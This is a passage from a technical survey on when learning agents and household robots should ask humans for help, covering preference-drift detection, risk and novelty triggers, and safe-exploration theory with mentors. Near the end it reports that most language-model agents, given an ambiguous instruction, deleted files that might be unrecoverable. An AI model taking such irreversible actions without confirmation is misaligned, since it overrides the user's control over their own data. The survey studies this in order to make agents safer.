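People's judgements can also change while the inputs look the same. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an assistant that schedules meetings for a user who likes to hold them in restaurants. When a pandemic begins, the user no longer wants to meet there, but the requests for meetings may read exactly as before. An assistant that isn't told about the pandemic will keep booking tables. Preferences can also drift without any outside event. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, describes changing preferences as a central concern of continual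 alignment, the stage at which developers keep a model in line with what people want.

### Detecting a change with random audits

Random audits can reveal all three kinds of change, provided that the reward model's error rate rises. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a standard way to decide when the rise is more than bad luck. Take a reward model that normally makes the wrong prediction in 10% of audits, and suppose the designer wants to know if this rises to 30%. A running score S starts at zero, and each audit updates it:

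S = max(0, S + ln(probability of the result at 30% / probability of the result at 10%))

A wrong prediction adds ln(0.3 / 0.1), or 1.10. A right one subtracts 0.25, since ln(0.7 / 0.9) is −0.25. While the true error rate is 10%, S falls by 0.12 per audit on average, so it stays close to zero. Once the rate is 30%, S rises by an average of

0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25 ≈ 0.154

Evidence is measured here in nats, which use natural logarithms. With an alarm threshold of ln 1000, or 6.91 nats, and an average of 0.154 nats per label, the detector needs about 6.91 / 0.154 = 45 labels. At one audit per 1,000 steps, collecting them takes 45,000 steps, or 12.5 hours at one decision a second.

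The threshold also limits false alarms, which come at least 1,000 audits, or 17 days, apart on average. If the designer wanted no more than one false alarm every three years, the threshold would have to be ln 63,000. The detector would then need 72 labels, or 20 hours, to detect a change, so this large reduction in false alarms adds less than a day to the delay.

Small changes take much longer to find. A detector set for a rise from 10% to 12% needs about 3,300 labels, or 57 days at the same audit rate. Leaving the detector set for 30% doesn't shorten the wait, because S then tends to fall whenever the true error rate is below about 19%.

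A serious change may also affect only a few decisions. If a new rule about knives raised the overall error rate from 10% to 10.2%, even a detector tuned to that exact change would need about 310,000 labels, or 15 years of audits, to detect it. A separate detector for knife decisions would need only seven wrong predictions in a row, though the robot would have to audit those decisions more often to find the errors quickly.

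The labels should come from random audits because a trigger picks unusual cases. If the robot gave the detector answers to its most uncertain questions, the error rate could rise just because the trigger had become better at finding doubtful cases. The error rate could also stay flat even if the owner's wishes changed on matters where the robot was confident.

### What tests on inputs miss

Many change detectors use no human answers and look only for changes in the inputs, the model's confidence or its outputs. They can't detect a change that affects only people's judgements. If the owner starts to judge the same behaviour differently and nothing else changes, every sequence of the robot's observations and actions is as probable as before. A test that uses only those sequences will therefore raise an alarm exactly as often as it would have without the change. If it raises false alarms in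 5% of periods, it will catch 5% of these changes, by chance. More data and better embeddings don't help. The same limit applies to any calculation that uses only the robot's observations and actions and human answers collected before the change, including novelty scores and ensemble disagreement.

Saeed and colleagues show that detectors can respond very differently even to changes that affect the inputs or outputs. They tested each detector on streams of 200 familiar items followed by 200 shifted ones, using 50 streams for each type of shifted data. The table shows the share of streams in which each detector found the change, and the average delay, for the larger language model.

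| What the detector tracks | New subject areas | Requests that fit no option | New mix of right answers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 97%, after 22 items | 94%, after 70 | 0% | 5% |
| Distance from familiar inputs | 98%, after 11 | 98%, after 6 | 0% | 5% |
| Mix of the model's own answers | 94%, after 10 | 98%, after 10 | 99%, after 36 | 10% |

The first two detectors, which used CUSUM, missed the third change because each item still looked familiar and only the proportions had changed, for example with far more news stories about sport. Counting how often the model gave each answer revealed the change, but with twice as many false alarms as intended. The change hadn't made the model less accurate, so asking people questions would have gained little even when a detector correctly found the change.

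In another test, the researchers removed the correct answer from the list of options. Their distance measure flagged none of these cases because it used only the text of the question. The full method, which combined several measures of uncertainty, declined to answer about 40% of them. The benchmark didn't include changes in people's judgements, but a model that answers confidently when every option is wrong would probably handle such changes no better.

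### Watching reactions and results

People often show that they are dissatisfied before anyone asks them. In *ARF-RLHF*, Zhang (2025) trained a small network to classify a user's next message as a negative, neutral or positive reaction to a chatbot's last response. It was right 70% to 76% of the time on five sets of messages. The system uses these labels to train a reward model, which it keeps updating as preferences change. In a simulation that introduced a new preference every 500 steps and penalized old ones, the reward model followed the changes.

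Watching for people's reactions can reveal a change in their judgement without using the query budget, but only if they react. A household robot's owner may say nothing for weeks about towels on the wrong shelf, or may be annoyed about something else. Reactions also cover a biased sample of decisions, unlike random audits, because people are more likely to comment on what they notice.

A robot could also decide when to ask by watching its own results. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, an agent asks for an action when its progress stalls or reverses, within a limited budget and with a minimum wait between questions. On a simulated robot arm that learned to pick up a cube, this rule reached a 100% success rate with 13.2% of the query budget. An agent that always asked used 26.6%, and one that never asked succeeded 61% of the time. But asking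 at random also reached 100% success, with 12.6% of the budget and a slightly higher score after deductions. The paper tested only this task and attributes the result to its simplicity, which made many moments about equally good for asking.

A lifelong learner that has stopped improving may be stuck, or it may have mastered the task. The agent in this experiment still asked occasionally after it had learned to pick up the cube, and the paper suggests a rule that stops all questions once the success rate is high enough. That rule is safe only if the measure of success reflects what people currently want. If the owner's wishes change and the robot measures its results with the old reward model, the results will look as good as before.

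### Keeping some questions for surprises

Zliobaite, Bifet and colleagues (2014) point out in *Active learning with drifting streaming data* that the most uncertain cases cluster around the decision boundary, the line between cases that get different answers. A learner that asks only about those cases may miss changes farther away. In the window example, the robot would ask about mild days and never discover that the owner, who now has asthma, wants the windows shut on hot ones. The paper develops strategies that combine asking about uncertain cases with choosing some at random and spreading questions over time. In its experiments, these strategies reacted well to changes anywhere in the data.

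Aguiar and Cano describe the main strategies of this kind. One raises its uncertainty threshold after each question and lowers it when the learner doesn't ask. For example, if each question raised the threshold by 1% and each step without one lowered it by 0.01%, the learner would settle at about one question per 100 steps. This keeps the learner asking as the reward model becomes more confident, whereas a fixed threshold would stop producing questions. A second strategy varies the threshold randomly, so the learner sometimes asks about cases it is confident about. A third, which scikit-activeml implements as *Split*, combines the adjustable threshold with questions about randomly chosen cases. In a household robot, those random questions could also supply data for the CUSUM detector.

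A threshold that holds the rate steady prevents the robot from asking more when everything has just changed. Aguiar and Cano therefore raise the labelling budget for a set period whenever a detector finds a change. On seven artificial and seven real data streams, this often improved accuracy more than a permanent increase in the budget did. In most cases, it also beat existing strategies while using a similar number of labels or fewer. These were classification problems, where a wrong answer doesn't affect what the learner sees next.

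For the household robot, one audit per 1,000 steps comes to about 58 questions a day. At that rate, the robot would need almost two days after an alarm to collect 100 fresh answers. At five times the rate, it would need less than six hours, but the owner would spend about 19 minutes a day answering while the higher rate lasted. A low normal rate saves the owner's time but delays the alarm. Aguiar and Cano similarly note that small labelling budgets leave longer gaps between labels, which makes a change harder to spot.

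The robot also has to work out which kind of change set off the alarm, because this determines whether it should reweight its old answers, add to them or discard some. Chen and colleagues note that continual alignment has to reweight competing memories of preferences instead of treating all past knowledge as equally reusable. One direct check is to repeat some old questions. The recorded clips haven't changed, so if the owner's new answers differ from the old ones by more than noise would explain, the owner's judgement must have changed.

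Asking for feedback can be useful even when performance hasn't dropped. Saeed and colleagues compared two rules for deciding whether a model should learn from a new batch of labelled examples. The first rule updated the model only after detecting a shift in the inputs or a drop in accuracy. It never adapted the smaller model to the set where "none of the above" was often right, because the model was already doing about as well there as usual. The second rule trained a trial version and kept it if it did significantly better on 80 examples set aside for testing. On the same data, the trial version improved accuracy by 18 to 26 percentage points.

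The second rule could also be too cautious. With the larger model, it rejected improvements of 2.5 to 7.5 points on another dataset in all three runs, because 80 examples were too few to rule out luck. A robot that used this rule would need two sets of answers after each change, one to learn from and one to check whether the learning had helped.

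## Asking before high-stakes decisions

If a household robot asked for help only when it was uncertain or the situation was new, it would not ask before carrying boiling water across the kitchen for the thousandth time, even though one slip could scald someone. It would, however, ask where to put a new ornament, when choosing the wrong shelf would do almost no harm.

### Chance of error times cost of error

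Under the expected-loss rule, the robot asks if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that acting alone would be a mistake, L is the cost of that mistake and c is the cost of a question. With c = 2 and some invented values, the two cases come out the right way round:

| Decision | p | L | Expected loss | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the boiling water | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 | Yes |
| Place the ornament | 40% | 1 | 0.4 | No |

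The rule is a simplified value-of-information calculation. It assumes that asking always prevents the mistake, and it ignores the value of what the robot learns from the answer for later decisions. If the owner would make the same mistake with probability q, the expected gain from asking is only (p − q)L, which is zero, however high the stakes, when the owner spills water as often as the robot does.

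Dividing both sides by L gives a threshold of c/L for p, which is 0.02%, or one in 5,000, for the boiling water. The robot therefore has to distinguish a risk of one in 1,000 from a risk of one in 10,000 for the mistakes it has seen least often.

### Novelty and risk together

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, combined a novelty trigger with a risk trigger. They point out that many tasks have bottlenecks, familiar steps that leave little room for error, such as bringing a fork to someone's mouth. Their robot arm starts by copying recorded demonstrations, then works alone and requests a takeover when it needs one. The method has four parts:

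1. **Novelty.** An ensemble of five policies proposes actions, and novelty is the variance of these proposals, averaged over the components of the action.
2. **Risk.** Another network estimates Q, the chance that the robot will reach its goal from its current state. Risk is 1 − Q. During training, the target for Q is 1 at the goal. Elsewhere it is 0.9999 times the estimate for the next step, so the outcome of each run spreads back to the steps that led to it.
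3. **Thresholds.** The designer chooses a budget α, the share of steps at which the robot should ask. With α = 0.01, the robot requests a takeover if its novelty or its risk exceeds the 99th percentile of the values in states it has visited. It recalculates both percentiles after every attempt.
4. **Handing back.** The robot resumes control only when its risk is below the median and its proposed action is closer to the person's than average. A robot whose risk has dropped from the 99th percentile to the 90th has to keep waiting, which prevents control from passing rapidly back and forth.

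With percentiles, the designer doesn't have to decide what a risk of 0.3 means. In a simulated test with α = 0.01, the novelty trigger caused takeovers in 1.15% of steps and the risk trigger in 0.79%. But a percentile measures only relative risk, so a robot in a padded playroom would ask about as often as one in a workshop full of saws. The risk score also covers only p, so it counts every failure equally, whether the robot drops a ring or crushes a finger.

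In that test, the arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. All but the last method in the table started from 30 demonstrations and trained for 10,000 steps. The last method only copied a larger set of demonstrations.

| Method | Unaided successes out of 100 | Human actions beyond the first 30 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 4,153 |
| Without the novelty trigger | 49 | 2,555 |
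| Without the risk trigger | 49 | 936 |
| Person chooses when to take over | 57 | 1,705 |
| Demonstrations only | 24 | 1,317 |

Removing either trigger lowered the success rate by a third. However, the full method collected 2.4 times as many human actions as the version in which the person chose the timing, because its strict rule for handing back control makes takeovers longer. Some of its lead over that version may come from the extra data rather than better timing. It interrupted the person less often, with 84 takeovers compared with 124.

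Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks per session on average, compared with 5.1 for the next best method. The robots also requested fewer takeovers (7.9 instead of 10.0), and people found more pairs of cards (33 instead of 21). When people had no card game and watched all three robots, choosing when to step in, the robots again completed only 5.1 tasks.

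These results apply only indirectly to reinforcement learning, because the arm learns by imitation. It stays close to what a person has shown it, while a reinforcement learner looks for better actions that nobody has demonstrated. The arm could also confirm that it had succeeded by checking whether the ring was on the cylinder, but a lifelong learner often has only its reward model for judging success.

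*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) compares ThriftyDAgger with a trigger that predicts when the agent's action will differ from an expert's. The new method spreads these predictions back to earlier steps, so the agent can ask before it reaches the difficulty. In simulated driving, agents trained with the new trigger succeeded in 82% of test drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 84% for the expert. Each method received about 2,000 steps of help, so extra data can't explain the difference. Without spreading predictions back, the new method's success rate fell to 57%. On a simple test road, ThriftyDAgger asked for help even on clear straight stretches, while the new trigger asked only near traffic cones and a roadblock. The expert was a program, and Cai and colleagues did not test the method with people.

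### Learning what a mistake would cost

To use the expected-loss rule, a robot also needs to know L. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies an agent that knows its task but not which side effects people mind, such as breaking a vase on the way to the door. The agent learns from people's answers whether an action has no side effect, a mild one or a severe one, and assigns a penalty of 0, 5 or 10 accordingly.

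The agent first groups states by features, such as whether there is a vase or a carpet. In each round, it asks about at least one state from every group, and about more states from groups where the latest answers differed most from its predictions. It also chooses the form of the question, such as approval or a correction, based on how much it expects to learn, how much effort the person would need to answer, and how likely they are to reply. It then retrains its model of side effects and repeats the process until the query budget runs out.

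Anand and Saisubramanian call the chosen states "critical" because the agent has a lot to learn there, whether or not a mistake would be dangerous. Once the agent knows that vases break badly on hard floors, it has little reason to ask about them again. The method therefore complements a risk trigger, because the agent can use it to learn how harmful different mistakes are, and the trigger depends on that information.

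In four simulated tasks, the method caused about as much harm as the alternatives or less. Avoiding harm often slowed the agent down. In the vase task, its average score for reaching the goal was 63 (lower is better), compared with 36 for an agent that ignored side effects and 54 for one that knew all the penalties in advance. The simulated people never made mistakes. The researchers also gave the agent exactly the features that determined the harm, which a robot in a real home would first have to discover. In the vase task, these features had only three possible combinations.

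### States with no way back

A decision that could lead to an irreversible mistake is clearly high-stakes. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, built a reinforcement learner that detects when it has made such a mistake. They call a state irreversible if the agent can't get back from it to where it started, for example after knocking an object off a table. A classifier estimates the probability that the current state is reversible, and the agent asks a person to reset the environment when that probability falls below 0.5.

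At each reset, the person also labels the agent's recent history. Every state after an irreversible one must also be irreversible, so the agent can find the point of no return by asking about the middle state, then about the middle of whichever half contains that point, and so on. Labeling a history of 25,000 steps this way takes about 15 answers.

The labels train the classifier and also teach the agent to avoid irreversible states, which earn a lower reward than any other state. In two simulated tasks that involved moving objects, the agent needed 80 and 124 resets, or about one per 25,000 steps. Some earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many. The agent used about 1,000 labels in one task and 2,100 in the other. In a running task, it needed about 750 resets and 8,700 labels. An agent that received a label at every one of its three million steps needed roughly as many resets.

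With this trigger, the robot asks for help only after the damage is done. A person can put a simulated object back on the table but can't restore a broken vase. A designer could instead apply the classifier to the state the robot predicts its next action will produce, and have the robot ask before acting if the classifier flags that state. This would require accurate predictions and a classifier trained on similar accidents.

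Xie and colleagues also proved a limit on how much reward the agent loses through the classifier's errors, but it depends on the largest error in any state. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.005 in even one state makes the limit too loose to be useful. They warn that if irreversible states first appear late in training, the classifier may make mistakes and delay the next request for help. This matters for a lifelong learner because it is likely to meet some of its worst hazards late.

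### Variance of return

A reinforcement learner can also get a measure of stakes from its own reward. Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, had an agent ask an expert for its next action when the variance of its return reached a threshold. Many agents already learn Q, which in this case is the expected return R. This one also learns M, the expected value of R², from the reward r and its estimates for the next step:

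M = r² + 2γr Q(next) + γ² M(next)

The variance is then M − Q². (The printed formula leaves out the r in the middle term, which the derivation requires.)

If a mistake costs L with probability p and nothing else varies, the variance is p(1 − p)L². This takes the stakes into account, but it can rank decisions differently from expected loss, as these invented cases show:

| Decision | p | L | Expected loss | Variance |
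|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the boiling water | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 | 99,900 |
| Place the ornament | 40% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Carry a tray of glasses upstairs | 50% | 100 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Force open a jar that will certainly break | 100% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Variance depends on the square of L, so it puts the boiling water far above the glasses, although the water's expected loss is only a fifth as large. A cautious designer might want that. The jar is a more serious problem, because a robot that is certain to fail has no variance in its outcome and so never asks for help. Variance also includes luck that no mentor could change.

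The experiments used small grid worlds. In two, the floor was slippery, and the agent moved in its chosen direction with a probability of 0.45, plus the chance that a random move took it the same way. The expert's moves never slipped, so asking for help also removed the risk of slipping. In a third, the agent could see only a five-by-five patch around it and often couldn't tell where it was. Singi and colleagues compared the ten states the agent rated most variable with the ten that actually were. In each world, between six and eight matched.

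The agent with the variance trigger never used the expert during training. The method it was compared with learned when to ask by treating a request as one more action with a penalty, and needed about 70,000 expert answers in training. The two performed about equally well in one slippery world. In the world with restricted vision, the variance trigger did better when expert answers were capped at three to eight.

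The rival agent won in the world with a dangerous shortcut. It learned to head for the shortcut because it could get help there, while the agent with the variance trigger had learned to act alone and took the longer route. But in a home, a designer might prefer the longer route. A robot that relies on being rescued may carry knives past a toddler because it expects its owner to take over, and the owner may be unavailable.

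### Too few disasters to learn from

All these risk estimates come from experience, which usually contains few disasters. The ring-threading arm had plenty of failures to learn from, since a robot trained on demonstrations alone failed 76 times out of 100, but a household robot may never have scalded anyone. After n safe trips, the chance of an accident on each trip could still be as high as 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. The robot would need 15,000 safe trips, or about four years at ten a day, to show that the chance is below the 0.02% threshold.

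A cautious robot could use 3/n in place of p, and ask until 3L/n fell below c. It would then ask 3L/c questions, which together cost as much as three accidents. For the boiling water, that is 15,000 questions. This caution is worthwhile only if the questions prevent at least three accidents, or if the designer has set L too low. Percentile thresholds don't solve the problem, because they only rank the same unreliable estimates.

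One approach is to learn what success looks like and ask for help when a run stops resembling it. *ARMADA* (2025), a system that calls in human help for robots, avoids classifiers that need examples of failure, on the grounds that collecting these in advance scales poorly. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained detectors only on successful runs. The best ones had a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing scores 50%. If conditions stay the same, the method can limit how often successful runs cause false alarms, but it does not guarantee a limit on missed failures.

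*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that aims to separate harmless novelty from real trouble. It raises an alarm only if recent observations are unfamiliar and the robot's proposed actions are also scattered. Over five tasks, it caught 91% of failures and raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. When either sign alone could trigger an alarm, it caught every failure but raised false alarms in 95% of successful runs. With a stricter kind of threshold, using either sign caught 93% of failures and raised false alarms in 57% of successful runs. Römer and colleagues suggest using either sign where a failure could endanger people. ThriftyDAgger combines its triggers in the same way.

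Those false-alarm rates would be hard to tolerate in a home. If one run in 1,000 failed and the more selective detector performed as it did in the tests, only about one alarm in 385 would be real. Detectors trained on success also have trouble with cases like the boiling water, because a dangerous but familiar step looks exactly like past successes until something starts to go wrong. The same limit applies to *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), which gives novelty a negative value because it can be a sign of danger.

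### Disasters without the damage

A designer can also collect examples of disasters in a simulator. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), a simulator learns from recordings of the real environment. A person then plays in it for a few minutes and can crash as often as they like. A person also looks at pairs of clips from these sessions, chooses the one they prefer in each pair, and says whether safety was the reason.

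In one suggested setting, the reward model's target probability is 0.75 for an ordinary preference and 1 for a preference based on safety. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of about 1.1 between the two clips' total rewards meets the ordinary target. No finite gap meets the safety target, so training keeps lowering the unsafe clip's reward. In experiments with real users on a simulated racing track, using these reasons made the deployed agent significantly safer in some cases, but sometimes reduced its performance. The remaining difficulty is that the simulator also learns from recordings, so it may simulate spilled water badly if they contain no spills.

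People can also supply examples by preventing accidents. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* describes a method from 2018 in which a person blocks catastrophic actions until a program trained on those decisions can take over. Each blocked action provides a training example without causing harm, but someone has to watch the agent until the program takes over.

Small incidents are more common than disasters and may give warning of them. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models the rate of incidents as a baseline plus a contribution from each past incident, which fades with time. If a robot normally slips 0.1 times an hour and each slip adds 0.4 to that rate, it is five times as likely as usual to slip just after a first slip. The paper also reports an exploratory analysis of records of AI coding agents. In 78 sessions reserved for testing, which contained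 52 errors, taking past errors into account improved predictions of when errors would occur by 10 nats, equivalent to making each error about 21% more probable under the model.

Yan and colleagues then trained a policy that decides when a person should take control and when to return it to the AI, given the cost of supervision. In simulations, the policy did better than leaving either the person or the AI in charge throughout. Their model assumes that the mix of small and large incidents stays the same. Under that assumption, a household robot could estimate its risk of scalding someone from how often it slips, provided somebody knows what share of slips end in a scald. In the records of coding agents, errors predict more errors, but this doesn't show that minor errors predict disasters.

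Finally, people can specify the stakes themselves, since they already know that boiling water is dangerous. *RUBAS* (2026) uses written scoring criteria to train language-model agents for safety. In one test, a user gave an ambiguous instruction to clear unnecessary files. Most of the other agents deleted files that might have been impossible to recover, while the one trained with the criteria asked for confirmation. This is a single example, but the approach is simple to apply in a home, where the owner could require the robot to ask before it handles boiling water, knives or medicines, however confident it is. Such a list covers only the dangers people think of, and might omit leaving a chair under an open window in a house with a toddler.

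## What can be guaranteed when mistakes are irreversible

Lists, simulators and records of past accidents all omit some dangers, so a household robot will sometimes have to choose between actions it knows nothing about, with no way to undo the result. Theorists have studied what a learner can guarantee in this situation, and most of their positive results rely on a mentor the agent can ask for help.

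### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the basic difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, with no way to tell which is which. If Heaven is worth 1 per step and Hell 0, an agent that tosses a coin loses half a million in reward on average over a million steps. Any other rule does at least as badly in one of the two possible worlds. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an earlier version of the example and adds that algorithms built to learn in a wide range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they try everything.

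Most theorems about reinforcement learning assume that mistakes can be undone, either because the agent starts again after each attempt or because it can get from any state to any other. Other theorems set a lower standard, comparing the agent only with the best it could still do from its present state. An agent trapped in a terrible state can meet this standard, because nothing better is available to it.

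Even the lower standard is dangerous to aim for. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers agents that are sure to meet it eventually in every computable environment. Such an agent must keep retrying every course of action, because one more try might bring maximal reward forever. If some course of action destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, its chance of surviving k tries is at most (1 − ε)^k. With ε = 0.01 and 500 tries, the bound is about 0.7%. The agent escapes only if the fatal course of action becomes unavailable. The paper counts this as incapacitation, because an agent with normal abilities in the real world could always destroy itself. The proof assumes that no course of action in the real environment yields near-maximal rewards forever.

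### Deferring while there is something to learn

Cohen and colleagues therefore designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves all exploration to a mentor. Mentee assigns probabilities to a list of possible worlds and a list of possible mentor policies, and updates these probabilities as it learns. When it acts alone, it does whatever has the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. The more it expects its beliefs to change from watching the mentor for the next few steps, the more likely it is to defer.

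Mentee asks for help less and less often because it has only a finite amount to learn. If it starts with 1,024 equally likely combinations of world and mentor, it has 10 bits of uncertainty, so it can expect to gain a hundredth of a bit at most 1,000 times. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of deferring goes to zero and that Mentee's reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, provided that the true world and the true mentor are among those Mentee considers.

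In one test, a simplified version of Mentee moved around a ten-by-ten grid in which about a fifth of the squares held traps that imposed a penalty of 30 per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor did. It also beat three agents that explored for themselves until they fell into traps.

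The guarantee covers only exploration. Cohen and colleagues warn that Mentee could still destroy itself while acting alone if it generalizes badly from what it has seen. For example, a robot that has watched its owner clean with bleach and, separately, with vinegar might conclude that mixing them would work better, when the mixture releases toxic chlorine gas.

### Pessimism about untried actions

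In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) have the agent plan for the worst plausible world. The agent collects world-models, starting with those it considers most probable, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then picks the policy whose worst result across those models is best.

Suppose the robot's usual way of cleaning is worth 0.6, and it has three models of what happens if it mixes the products:

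| Model | Belief | Value of mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing works well | 70% | 0.9 |
| Mixing helps a little | 26% | 0.8 |
| Mixing makes poisonous fumes | 4% | 0 |

With β = 0.95, the robot considers only the first two models. The worst case is 0.8, so it mixes the products. With β = 0.97, it also considers the third model, which lowers the worst case to 0, so it keeps to its usual method.

Extreme caution would stop the robot from learning anything, so it sometimes defers to the mentor. At each step, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates the value of following that mentor in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. If it draws the first world-model and a mentor who mixes the products, the value of deferring is 0.9 and its own worst-case value is 0.6. With a margin drawn uniformly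 between 0 and 2, it defers with probability 0.15. If its worst-case value is 0 for every action, it always defers.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's results eventually match the mentor's at least, and that its questions become vanishingly rare. Their safety theorem concerns any event that has never happened before. Let w be the agent's initial belief in a world identical to the real one, except that all reward stops forever once the event occurs. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

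1 − (1 − β) / w

Until the event happens, this imaginary world predicts the same observations as the real one, so no evidence can make it less likely relative to the real one. If β is high enough, the imaginary world stays among the models the agent considers, and the agent avoids the event or asks for human feedback. With w = 0.001, a 99% guarantee needs β = 0.99999.

It is enough that the mentor wouldn't cause the event. The designer doesn't have to describe it, and neither the agent nor the mentor has to recognize it as a catastrophe. This is an advantage over takeovers, because an owner who would never mix the two products may not notice that the robot is about to mix them.

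However, the theorem protects only against events that have not happened before. Once the mentor has caused an event, perhaps by accident, the agent is free to repeat it. The agent also needs a list of models that includes a correct model of the real world, and calculating with such a list is intractable in general. The performance results describe only the agent's eventual behavior and set no limit on how long it takes to get there or how many questions it asks first.

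### Acting alone only where the mentor might do the same

Kosoy obtains actual rates by assuming a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes how the world works and how the mentor behaves. The mentor must never do anything that destroys long-term value, and must have at least a small chance of taking the best action in every state.

From time to time, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and plans as if it were true. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it still holds, and it delegates the decision if the mentor would never take that action here under even one of them. An action that passes the check is safe under every remaining hypothesis, because the mentor might take it and the mentor avoids traps.

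A discount factor γ gives the agent an effective horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. The bound on its regret grows as the 3/4 power of this horizon, and the bound on its delegations grows as the 1/4 power. For a horizon of a million steps, this gives a regret of about 32,000 and about 32 delegations. Both bounds also contain a factor that grows as N^1.5 for N hypotheses, so 100 hypotheses multiply both figures by 1,000, which makes the regret bound useless at this horizon.

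Regret here is how far the agent falls short of the best policy, not of the mentor's policy. Kosoy points out that always delegating would not keep regret low, because an acceptable mentor may take the best action only rarely. The agent learns from the mentor which actions are safe, and uses its own model of the world to work out which are best.

Some risk remains because the agent permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability falls too low. In the million-step example, the cut-off is about 3%, ignoring constants. If the true hypothesis falls below that by chance, the agent may enter a trap. The finite list of states is a bigger obstacle for a household robot, whose sensors almost never give the same readings twice.

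### Multiplying the chances of survival

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not assume the finite list of states or the Bayesian beliefs. At each of T steps, the agent observes a situation x described by n numbers and either acts or asks the mentor. The payoff of an action is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps.

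Small risks matter because the payoffs from each step are multiplied together. A payoff of 0.999999 at every step leaves a 37% chance of surviving a million steps. The total regret, which is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's, therefore has to shrink. Most online learning theorems require only the average regret per step to shrink.

The agent never sees the payoffs. A robot that has carried a pan safely knows only that nothing went wrong, and not whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million. It learns solely from the mentor's actions, and needs some way to apply them elsewhere. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption local generalization. If the mentor takes some action in situation x′, then taking that action in situation x instead of the mentor's choice for x changes the payoff by at most

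L × (distance between x and x′)

where L is a constant. Suppose the owner has shown the robot how to carry a pan at 60°C, and L is 0.0001 per degree. Carrying a pan at 62°C the same way then adds at most 0.0002 to the risk.

### Why rare questions aren't enough

Local generalization alone doesn't make an agent safe if it seldom asks for help. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks on a vanishing share of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as T grows, even if it knows L and every situation in advance. The agent can therefore be almost certain to cause a catastrophe where the mentor would be perfectly safe.

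The proof divides the numbers from 0 to 1 into equal sections. In each section, a separate coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe. The other action is also safe at the section's edges, but becomes riskier towards the middle, as fast as L allows. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the perfectly safe action can switch between neighbouring sections without breaking local generalization. Because the coin tosses are separate, an answer about one section doesn't help predict which action is safe in the next.

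If T = 1,000,000, L = 1 and the agent asks 1,000 questions, it gets no answer in at least 9,000 of the 10,000 sections. It therefore guesses in at least 90% of steps, and about half of those guesses are wrong. Each wrong action has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Over 450,000 wrong actions, the agent should expect about 11 catastrophes, and the chance of having none is roughly 1 in 77,000.

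The number of sections must be neither too large nor too small. With a million sections, the agent would be wrong just as often, but each mistake would do so little harm that the agent would survive with a probability of at least 61%. With 1,000 sections, it could ask about every one. Whenever the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks toward zero, there is some number of sections in between for which it fails.

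The construction only works if the mentor's policy gets more complicated as T grows. This suggests limiting how complicated the mentor's policy can be. The usual measure is the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of situations where every way of assigning one of two actions to each situation matches some possible policy. For example, policies that open the windows above some temperature and shut them below it have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them opens the windows at one temperature and shuts them at a higher one.

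### Two reasons to ask

The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. It starts by choosing a finite set of candidate policies that approximates the class. At each step it does the following:

1. With a fixed probability p, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
2. It selects a candidate, usually at random in proportion to the weights, and looks at the action that candidate proposes.
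3. It finds the nearest stored situation in which the mentor took that same action. If this is farther away than a threshold, it asks, does what the mentor does, and stores the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The random questions, taken from label-efficient prediction, limit how often the agent acts differently from the mentor. The distance test limits how much harm each difference can do. Because the test compares the current situation only with those where the mentor took the proposed action, it also detects new actions in familiar surroundings. A robot about to put bleach in the food cupboard would ask, even if it knew the cupboard well, because its owner has never put bleach anywhere similar.

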